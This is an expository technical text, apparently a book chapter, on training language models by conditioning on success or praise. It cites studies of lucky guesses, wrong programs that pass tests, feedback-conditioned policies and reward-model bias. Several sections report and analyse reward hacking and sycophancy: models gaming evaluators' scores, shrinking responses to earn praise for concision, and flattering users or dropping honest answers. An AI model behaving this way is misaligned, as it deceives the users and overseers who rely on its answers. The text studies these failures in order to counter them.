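Much of the trouble with repeated training comes from actions with unreliable results, and writing text seems free of this trouble. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is adding the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. For example, if the model adds the word "seven" to a sentence, the sentence will end in "seven".

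### Why text looks safe

As in any deterministic task, a policy that perfectly imitates successful texts writes them in their original proportions. In Russo's bound on training error, the factor $M$ is 1, so the bound includes no penalty for the policy meeting situations that were rare in its data. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact conditioned policy always gives a correct answer if the checker is also reliable, as when a program compares the final number with an answer key.

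Suppose a model guesses on a four-option question, picking each letter equally often. If the right answer is C, all its successful attempts chose C, so the exact policy conditioned on success always answers C for that question. A network can memorise the letter for a question in its training data, but on a new question of the same kind it is still right only a quarter of the time.

Russo's bound accounts for this through $\Delta$, the network's extra training penalty compared with the exact policy. A network that spreads its probability evenly over four letters has a penalty of $\log 4\approx1.39$, and the exact policy has none. The bound limits the difference in their success rates to $\sqrt{1.39/2}\approx0.83$, and the actual difference is 0.75. The model has no access to the answer key, just as the imitator in the prize-and-frog puzzle couldn't see the prize.

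### Where the certainty ends

Many language models also search the web, run programs or talk with users, and the results of those actions vary. Suppose half of a model's searches return a useful page, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time with a useful page and 10% of the time with a useless one. Out of 100 runs, 45 succeed after a useful page and 5 after a useless one. Useless pages therefore appear in 10% of the successful runs but after half of all searches in use, so $M$ is now 5. Training on the successful runs gives the model little practice with the pages that should make it search again.

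A user's reply has the same effect. A sales assistant's successful conversations are mostly with customers who were ready to buy, so they contain few examples of how to answer a doubtful customer.

In programming tasks, a model can succeed by luck even though a given program normally passes or fails the same tests every time. The model usually doesn't see the tests, and a wrong program can pass if no test reaches the faulty part.

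### When half the right answers are guesses

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 80. A quarter of the guesses are right, so it gets 40 questions right, half of them by guessing. Bayes' rule gives the same share:

$$P(\text{guess}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{0.8\times0.25}{0.8\times0.25+0.2\times1}=0.5.$$

A developer who keeps the correct answers trains on all 40 texts. Twenty of them contain a faulty argument followed by the right letter, and training pushes the model to reproduce every step of those arguments.

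The effect depends on why the model guessed. If the model can reason soundly about every question but does so in only a fifth of its attempts, one round of filtering raises that share to a half and the accuracy from 40% to 62.5%. Another round raises the share to 80%. But if the model can't solve the other 80 questions, all its correct answers to them are guesses, and the filter has no sound reasoning to select.

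Lucky guesses are rarer on open-ended questions. If the same questions required a number, and a guess were right once in 100 tries, guesses would make up only about 4% of the correct answers.

*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared open-ended and multiple-choice questions on geometry problems with diagrams. Training on correctness raised accuracy by 12.0 points with open-ended questions and by 5.6 with multiple choice. Part of that gap arises because a model that learns to solve a multiple-choice question it used to guess gains only 0.75 of a correct answer on average, since it was already right a quarter of the time. That would reduce a gain of 12 points to 9, so rewarding correct guesses during training may explain some of the remaining difference.

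Their remedy relies on guesses changing, as they tend to, when the model tries again. The program cuts off the model's reasoning partway, adds slight noise to the image, has the model finish several times, and gives a bonus when the answers agree. Four random guesses among four options produce 2.7 different answers on average, while sound reasoning should keep producing the same one.

The bonus raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 7.7 points with one training algorithm, but by only 0.9 points with GRPO. People checked 100 correct answers per benchmark and found faulty reasoning in an average of 25 without the bonus and 21 with it. One would expect a modest drop, since a model with a firm but mistaken reason for its choice will also give the same answer each time.

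### How often a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning

In that check by Wang and colleagues, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 11% on school science questions to 64% on MathVision, a set of hard visual maths problems. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct answers that three language models gave to maths problems without pictures. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that between 50% and 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fell below the paper's threshold for sound reasoning.

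These percentages depend heavily on which judge is used to assess the reasoning. Ding and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B, and found that many other models they considered objected to trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction. Longer answers also give a strict judge more to object to. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, the model with the most flawed answers was relatively strong, and the paper suggests its wordiness as a reason.

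*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports more favourable results, but on an easier test. Researchers read the models' correct answers to very hard questions and checked whether each question had at least one sound solution. In one set, the untrained model had a sound solution to 24 of the 25 questions it had answered correctly, and the model trained on correctness had one to 23 of 25. Because a question needs only one sound solution to pass, most questions can pass even if a large share of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

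The developer decides whether a right answer reached through flawed reasoning counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable checkers, notes that such an answer is a false positive only if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. A developer who only needs the final number for questions much like the training ones may not mind flawed reasoning. It matters more when the questions differ from those in training.

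### Whether training on correctness improves the reasoning

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program checks each answer and training raises the probability of the correct ones. Its algorithms usually differ from simple filtering, but Russo shows how close the two are. Let $\rho$ be the model's success rate, $\ell$ the penalty for imitating its own successes and $\theta$ the network's adjustable numbers. At the start of each round of filtering,

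$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho.$$

The first step of imitation therefore changes the network's weights in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. A developer who collects fresh answers after every step is using REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with a different step size.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this kind of training favours sound reasoning without ever checking it. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ their chance of reaching the right answer and $\beta$ the chance for the other attempts. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$. Sound attempts exceed it by

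$$(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)$$

on average, and the others fall short by $p(\alpha-\beta)$. Sound reasoning gains as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

With $p=0.2$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the average reward is 0.4. Sound attempts score 0.6 above it, and guesses score 0.15 below it on average. A guess that happens to be right also scores 0.6 above the average, the same as a sound solution, so guessing becomes less common only because three quarters of guesses fail.

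Training does little to remove a shortcut that nearly always works. If unsound attempts reach the right answer 95% of the time, perhaps because the model remembers it, one round of filtering raises the sound share from 20% to only 21%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unsound attempts can even reach the right answer more often than sound ones ($\beta > \alpha$), in which case training reinforces the bad reasoning. GRPO also relies on comparing attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct, however bad some of the arguments are.

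Wen and colleagues counted a question as solved only if at least one of up to 1,024 attempts had the right answer and reasoning that a judge model rated as sound. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on correctness beat the same model without that training on two recent sets of competition problems, at every number of attempts. The advantage was less clear on easier problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions.

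They also repeated the training and tracked the model's answers throughout. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, yet a substantial fraction of its answers still contained flawed reasoning.

When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers that relied on flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The two experiments used different models and judges, and either difference may explain why their results disagree.

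Other results suggest that this training hardly helps models on some questions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, on a group of questions models failed to learn, even the correct answers kept showing poor reasoning throughout training. The arithmetic predicts this if a model has no sound attempts to select. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut the written reasoning short to test whether it affected the answer. On some tasks, the answers stayed essentially the same. On 17 tasks, training also made an outside checker less able to reproduce the answer from the reasoning.

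In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. They planted mistakes in worked problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with no sign of improvement. Judging by these scores, the model got better at producing good solutions without getting better at recognising bad ones. The study tested only one small model on primary-school arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

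Developers can reward sound reasoning by including it in the success label. Ding and colleagues trained a small judge to assess reasoning, then gave 1 point to a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 to a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one sound, three flawed and four wrong. The average score is −0.375, so the flawed answers score above average and training encourages them. If a later group contains four sound, three flawed and one wrong, the average is +0.375 and training discourages the flawed answers. The model can therefore use shortcuts early on, but loses the incentive once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. The method lowered the share of flawed answers and improved accuracy on competition maths and a general science benchmark.

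### Tests that accept the same wrong program every time

A wrong program that passes a set of tests will pass them in every round, so repeating the procedure doesn't remove it, whereas a lucky win in the slot-machine game often turns into a loss when the policy plays again. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that random errors in up to 15% of the labels do little harm to training because they average out, unlike the errors from wrong programs that pass the tests.

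Programming tasks that accept wrong solutions are also common. Zhang cites an audit that checked tasks from two sets of programming problems and found that 25% to 28.5% of them accepted at least one wrong solution.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same 250 programming tasks. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests in training but failed the additional ones. About 48% were wrong, and most of the others had failed because of quirks in the additional tests.

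The harm to the finished model was surprisingly small. On new tasks, the version trained with more tests did only 0.2 points better, and Zhang's analysis makes a difference of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of wrongly rewarded programs also didn't grow during 400 steps of training. The untrained model already made the same errors, and in the largest group of wrongly accepted programs, all 55 were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce.

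That result may not hold where the same trick works on many tasks. Zhang cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which systematic false positives made performance level off below its best or collapse. Zhang also limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs.

### Asking for a good review

So far the label has been a yes or a no. Luo and colleagues use a written comment instead, such as "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose". They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. Let $x$ be the instruction, $o$ the model's response and $c$ the comment. The untrained model writes $o$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)$, and the evaluator then writes $c$ with probability $p_{\text{env}}(c\mid x,o)$. With unlimited data, training produces

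$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p_{\text{env}}(c\mid x,o).$$

Conditioning on a comment reweights the model's responses in the same way that conditioning on the number of parcels reweights the courier's roads. A developer might, for example, condition the model on the comment "correct and concise".

| Response | Share before | Chance of the comment | Share when asking for it |
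|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 10% | 80% | 57% |
| Right but long | 30% | 10% | 21% |
| Wrong | 60% | 5% | 21% |

Accuracy rises from 40% among all responses to 79% among those with this comment. The evaluator rarely praises a wrong response, but wrong responses are so common that they still make up about a fifth of the praised ones.

The first stage of training uses a fixed dataset. Qwen2.5-7B, the model to be trained, writes eight responses to each question. The program drops questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, and picks one right and one wrong response to each remaining question. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on both. The program then puts each comment between two special markers, places it before the question, and trains the model to produce the response it was written about.

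Picking one right and one wrong response per question changes the formula, because the data no longer follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the evaluator praises 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones. If the data kept the model's own proportions, half of the praised responses would be wrong, as in the even-split example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. With one response of each kind, only a tenth would be wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore avoided one of the method's standard failures before training began, because they knew the correct answers.

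In the second stage, the program draws a favourable comment from a pool and asks the policy for four new responses that would earn it. GPT-5-nano comments on each one, and the policy trains on each response with the comment it actually received. A response that was meant to earn praise but drew criticism becomes an example of what earns criticism.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five maths benchmarks and three general ones. GRPO used the scores from 0 to 10 that GPT-5-nano gave with its comments.

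| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Imitating correct responses only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Imitating correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On a fixed dataset, training only on correct responses worked slightly better than learning from comments on both correct and incorrect ones. Most of the comment-based method's improvement in maths came from the online rounds, which brought it level with GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead over GRPO means little, since changing only the number of questions per round moved the same average by 3.4 points.

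The comments didn't have to be very good. In a comparison with fewer questions per round, the model scored 32.8% in maths when trained on short remarks in the style of an ordinary user, and 35.3% when trained on comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

### Whether the policy follows the comment

Luo and colleagues changed the comment but kept the questions the same to test whether the comment controlled the policy. They used MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

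| Comment requested | Accuracy | Responses containing code | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly favourable | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but long-winded | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Wholly unfavourable | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The policy responds to the request, whereas an ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 76% and 78% when given the same comments.

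The untrained model scored 63.8%. Asking the trained model for answers that would earn praise raised the score by about 5 points, to 68.5%, while asking for answers that would earn criticism lowered it by about 47, to 17.1%. Answering badly on request is much easier than answering well, because any model that can solve a problem can also spoil the solution. The gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence that the policy learned what the comments mean, but much weaker evidence that it learned to solve more problems.

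In the third row, the requested comment begins with the word "correct", yet accuracy was about 10 points below that of the untrained model. The policy wrote code as requested, but its answers were often wrong. Code is easy to produce on request, whereas getting the answer right depends on the model's ability.

A similar problem disrupted the online rounds, where some favourable comments praised responses for being concise. When the pool included these comments, responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which short responses earn praise for concision and the policy then learns to write even shorter ones. After they removed comments about length from the pool, responses grew steadily longer, as they usually do when GRPO trains a model on maths.

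### Does it avoid reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in ways that the score's designer didn't want. Luo and colleagues claim that their method, the feedback-conditional policy, avoids it. The policy and GRPO reached about the same accuracy, but GPT-5-nano, the evaluator, gave GRPO's responses higher scores. Luo and colleagues infer that GRPO had partly learned to raise the evaluator's scores.

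That is possible, but the scores have other explanations. GPT-5-nano also judged rigour, completeness and clarity, so GRPO's responses may have scored higher because they were clearer. GRPO also trained directly on the scores and the other method didn't, which is enough reason to expect a difference. A second evaluator or human readers could have distinguished a better explanation from a flattering one, but the paper reports no such comparison. GRPO's accuracy in maths did not fall as its scores rose.

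The experiment also gave the policy little opportunity to fool its evaluator about correctness, because GPT-5-nano saw the reference answer to each question and the first stage used known correctness to balance the data. When a user asks for help with a letter or a medical worry, the evaluator would have no reference answer. All the comments also came from one model, so the results don't show how the method performs with several evaluators that miss different errors.

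The theory points the other way. Luo and colleagues show that their exact policy maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+\mid x,o)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $c^+$ is the favourable comment. The first term rewards responses that are likely to earn the comment, for whatever reason, and the second only keeps the policy near the untrained model. Russo's guarantee likewise covers the chance of receiving the comment and not the quality of the response. If an evaluator tends to praise confident wrong answers, the formula makes them more common. The shrinking responses look like a case of this, and Luo and colleagues had to remove the cause by hand. Their results support the method as a rival to GRPO in maths, but not the claim that it resists reward hacking.

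*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* raises a related concern that models trained on written criticism may learn to follow any criticism, including criticism that is wrong. The survey also notes that the field lacks formal results on when written feedback leads to better policies.

### Learning from a rewrite

Several methods from 2026 use the comment to improve a particular response instead of asking for praise in advance. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) describes DITTO, a model trained to imitate people, such as customers, students or characters in a novel. DITTO writes a draft, and a judge model scores it and explains what was wrong. DITTO then writes a second version with the explanation in its input, and the judge scores that too.

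GRPO trains the model on drafts and rewrites together. The program treats each rewrite as if the model had written it from the original instruction alone, so a good rewrite teaches the model to respond that way without help. A second training term improves the model's use of comments. When deployed, the model receives no comment, whereas the policy of Luo and colleagues always requires one.

DITTO also scores the rewrites anew during training, so a rewrite that follows bad advice and gets worse is penalized. Training a feedback-conditional policy only on a fixed dataset doesn't test whether its responses to requests for praise would earn praise.

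On ten tasks, DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO and 0.533 for the 8-billion-parameter model it started from. DITTO beat GRPO by 14 points on imitating a particular person and by 11 on tracking others' false beliefs. It did slightly worse than GRPO on two tasks, playing characters from books and imitating students' mistakes. In a game where characters have secrets to keep, GRPO made the model more likely to reveal them during training, while DITTO kept them better.

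Training on rewrites could bring back the problem of the prize and the frog, because the model rewrites its draft using information it won't have later. The model can learn a general lesson from a rewrite based on a comment like "you were too polite for an angry customer". But if the comment gives away the answer to a multiple-choice question, the rewrite will be correct for a reason that is missing from the model's normal input, and imitating it teaches the model to memorise that answer or to guess on the next question. DITTO's drafts offer some protection, since the model writes them without help and their scores count too.

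Sun and colleagues compare their method with Experiential RL, another 2026 approach, which keeps only the rewrites that pass a filter and trains the model to imitate them. Experiential RL is still success filtering, with a comment added to make successes more frequent. Sun and colleagues instead train on all the rewrites and use their scores. One reason they give is that a yes-or-no filter treats a barely acceptable rewrite the same as an excellent one.

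## Separating what evaluators value from what merely goes with praise

A filter that keeps every response an evaluator praised does so regardless of why the evaluator praised it. The response may have a quality the evaluator values, such as correctness. The praise may also be due to chance, and the same person would have criticised the same response on another day. Or the response may have swayed the evaluator with flattery, even though the evaluator doesn't want flattery. A trait like flattery, which goes with praise but isn't what the evaluator values, is a *spurious correlate*.

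### Correct answers and pleasing answers

Suppose a language model's answers can be correct, pleasing, both or neither, and the developer keeps the ones that earn praise.

| Answer | Share before | Chance of praise | Share among praised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and pleasing | 10% | 90% | 17.6% |
| Correct only | 20% | 60% | 23.5% |
| Pleasing only | 40% | 60% | 47.1% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 11.8% |

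Conditioning on praise raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 41% and the share of pleasing answers from 50% to 65%. The most common kind of answer is now one that is pleasing but wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general rule for this. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn high scores from a *reward model*, itself trained on people's choices between responses. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. Their rule carries over to conditioning on praise if the chance of praise, $p$, takes the place of their weight on each response. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share then changes by

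$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,p)}{\mathbb E[p]}.$$

For pleasing answers, dividing the covariance of 0.075 by the average chance of praise, 0.51, gives the rise of about 15 points. A trait becomes more common whenever responses that have it receive more praise on average, whatever the reason.

### More verdicts remove the noise but not the bias

Collecting more verdicts on each answer reduces the chance variation. If 100 people judge an answer that is correct but not pleasing, about 60 will praise it, give or take 5. But about 60 will also praise an answer that is pleasing but wrong, and asking more people only makes the estimate of that figure more precise.

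Methods that remove luck from the label would still leave flattery in it, because they remove only what the policy doesn't control, and the policy controls how much it flatters. ESPER conditions on a group's average return, and a developer could similarly label each answer with its average praise. A policy given a target of 90% would then write answers that evaluators praise 90% of the time, but those answers wouldn't necessarily be correct that often.

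In this example the averaged label happens to work very well. Only answers that are both correct and pleasing earn 90% praise, so a policy conditioned on that figure is always correct. Repeated rounds of conditioning on single verdicts approach the same result more slowly, with 94% correct answers after ten rounds.

### When the truth is unwelcome

Some questions have no answer that is both correct and pleasing. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan. The model gives an honest answer 60% of the time and an encouraging one 40%. Evaluators praise 40% of the honest answers and 60% of the encouraging ones.

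| Rounds of conditioning on praise | Honest answers | Average praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% |
| 5 | 16% | 57% |
| 10 | 3% | 59% |

Praise rises in every round, as it must under Russo's guarantee, while honesty almost disappears. Repetition reinforces encouragement because it earns praise every time, just as a wrong program can pass its tests every time.

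Removing the noise from the verdicts makes this worse. If the developer labels each answer with its average praise and asks for the higher figure, the policy stops giving honest answers after one round. A majority vote has nearly the same effect. Among 101 evaluators, an honest answer wins a majority about 2% of the time and an encouraging one about 98%, so honest answers make up 3% of those that pass. With noisy single verdicts, half of the honest answers' share survives the first few rounds.

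### What the data must contain

To separate the effects of two traits, a developer needs data in which they vary independently. If every correct answer were also pleasing and every wrong one displeasing, no method could determine which trait led to the praise.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this requirement "latent positivity", meaning that every combination of the relevant traits must have some chance of occurring. They also show that strong correlations do harm well before they become perfect. They used a formula to choose the better of two responses, with a weight of one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions. They trained reward models on these choices while varying the correlation between the two traits, then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

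| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would barely reveal the problem. These traits have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, which is widely used.

The people who give feedback can also create such correlations. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated users who wanted helpful answers and users who wanted harmless ones. Each group wrote its own kind of prompt. When the prompt fully revealed the user's aim, all three reward models they tried scored below 55% on prompts from the other group. Mixing the prompts between groups improved the results.

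Independent variation is necessary to identify the bias, but it isn't enough. The table of correct and pleasing answers contains all four combinations, so we can calculate that correctness and pleasingness each add the same 30 to 40 points to the chance of praise. Swapping the two names would leave the praise rates unchanged, so the verdicts don't show which trait the evaluators ought to reward. Someone has to supply that information, for example with an answer key or by stating which quality matters.

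### How much flattery sways people

Studies of people suggest that moderate agreement raises ratings but heavy flattery may not. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical cases and one with live conversations, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

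In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same language model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction.

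In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version had 81.9% of answers correct, the version without instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Conditioning on satisfied users could therefore select against the most reliable version. But the experiment didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so more polite disagreement might have closed the gap in ratings.

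The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the one without instructions, which already agreed with users often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Ratings rose as responses moved from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. A policy conditioned on human praise would probably learn mild affirmation, which is harder to notice than open sycophancy.

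### Where model evaluators differ from people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model evaluators on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one trait: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both responses in the pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per trait.

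People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three large language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The rewrites were effusive, which may be why people didn't favour them. Four reward models didn't choose the sycophantic version more often than people did, but they chose the longer version in 60% of pairs and the version with a list in about 90%. Across all five traits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

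Some of these biases come from the training data. When only one of two responses in that data used a list, people had preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned stronger versions of such tendencies. Across the five traits, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. A developer who replaces human feedback with a model's ratings may therefore be replacing one set of biases with another.

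Shapira and colleagues measured how often a reward model favours agreement over truth. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to agree with the user when agreement had the higher average score, and less likely otherwise.

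### Training on edited pairs

Edited responses can supply the missing combinations of traits. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given trait, added it to the response people had rejected, and trained the reward models to prefer the other one. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

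Results for individual traits varied widely around the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had not favoured these last two traits more than people did, so training them to penalise the traits overcorrected. Developers should therefore measure an evaluator's bias before trying to remove it.

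A developer can also edit the quality that matters instead of the unwanted trait. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers placed under an unrelated question and labeled as tied, because neither answers that question. These pairs should teach it to ignore differences in style.

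On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known better answers, Crome raised one reward model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also added artificial pairs reached 82.5%. Most of the gain over that method came from questions about safety and reasoning, and on ordinary chat Crome was sometimes slightly worse. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice better 22% of the time, with the rest tied. This result is encouraging, but GPT-4 may share some of the biases that Crome is meant to remove.

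### Correcting for a known trait

If a program can detect the unwanted trait, the developer can subtract it from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement with false beliefs from increasing. In their setting it is a penalty on the score of each agreeing response. For a policy conditioned on praise, the same calculation divides the weight of each response with the trait by

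$$\max\!\left(1,\;\frac{\text{praise rate with the trait}}{\text{praise rate without it}}\right).$$

In the table of correct and pleasing answers, evaluators praise 66% of pleasing answers and 36% of other answers, a ratio of 1.83. The correction keeps pleasing answers at 50% and raises correct ones to 47%, compared with 41% without it. On the business plan question, the ratio is 1.5 and honest answers stay at 60%. The correction doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model already had. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction in training and warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

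Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train a *causal reward model*, whose scores shouldn't change when an irrelevant trait changes. They sort responses into groups by that trait, such as length, and penalise the model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. They point out that if a bias is present throughout the data, collecting more of the same kind would not remove it.

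Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy by putting "Yes, you are right" before the correct response in 80% of pairs and before the wrong one in the other 20%. A perfect reward model would score the responses with this phrase higher on average, because 80% of them are correct, so the simple penalty would count this against it. The researchers therefore also tried grouping responses into preferred and rejected and comparing scores within each group, which does not penalize a perfect model. They report that their approach reduced all the biases they tested, including sycophancy and length.

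Both corrections require the developer to name the trait. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this requirement. Its reward model splits its internal description of a response into two parts and bases its score on only one. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever lets the network succeed. The paper reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But if flattery sways the people who supplied the preferences, it helps to predict their choices, so this training favors keeping it in the part that determines the score. The method is therefore better suited to traits that only accompany quality than to traits that mislead people.

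### When one correction feeds another bias

Suppressing one spurious correlate can make a policy rely more on others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

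Their explanation is that hedging takes up space, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Shorter responses may also leave less room to work out an answer, so bias need not account for the whole drop in accuracy. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, but the mechanism is plausible for other pairs of traits. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them.

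A fixed set of test responses can't rule out this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can give identical results on such a set and still help one starting policy and harm another. They recommend checking what the trained policy writes, including for traits that the correction didn't target. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to confirm that a correction had worked.

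### Evaluators with different weaknesses

A second evaluator helps most if their biases differ from the first evaluator's. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that two evaluators praise independently. If both have the praise rates in the first table, 50% of the kept answers are correct and 73% are pleasing. If the second evaluator instead ignores how pleasing an answer is, and praises 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, 65% of the kept answers are correct and 56% are pleasing.

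The difference is greater for the business plan. Two evaluators who like encouragement reduce the share of honest answers from 60% to 40% in one round, while the mixed pair raises it to 73%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest looking for such evaluators among both people and models. Three language models from different companies all favoured sycophantic responses, so adding a third model to two others may do little. People and models disagreed much more than the models did with each other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work combining several reward models only partly solved the problem, as one would expect if the models had learned from similar data.

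It may also matter who gives the feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who asked the question produces more sycophancy than feedback from someone else. A person with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this conjecture, but many chat services collect feedback from the person who asked.

### Asking about the quality itself

General praise combines everything an evaluator likes. A developer can instead ask evaluators whether each answer is correct, and condition on a "yes". Suppose they say yes to 90% of the correct answers in the first table, 30% of the pleasing wrong ones and 10% of the other wrong ones. Evaluators are still partly swayed by how pleasing an answer is, but 64% of the answers that pass are now correct, and the share that are pleasing stays at 50%.

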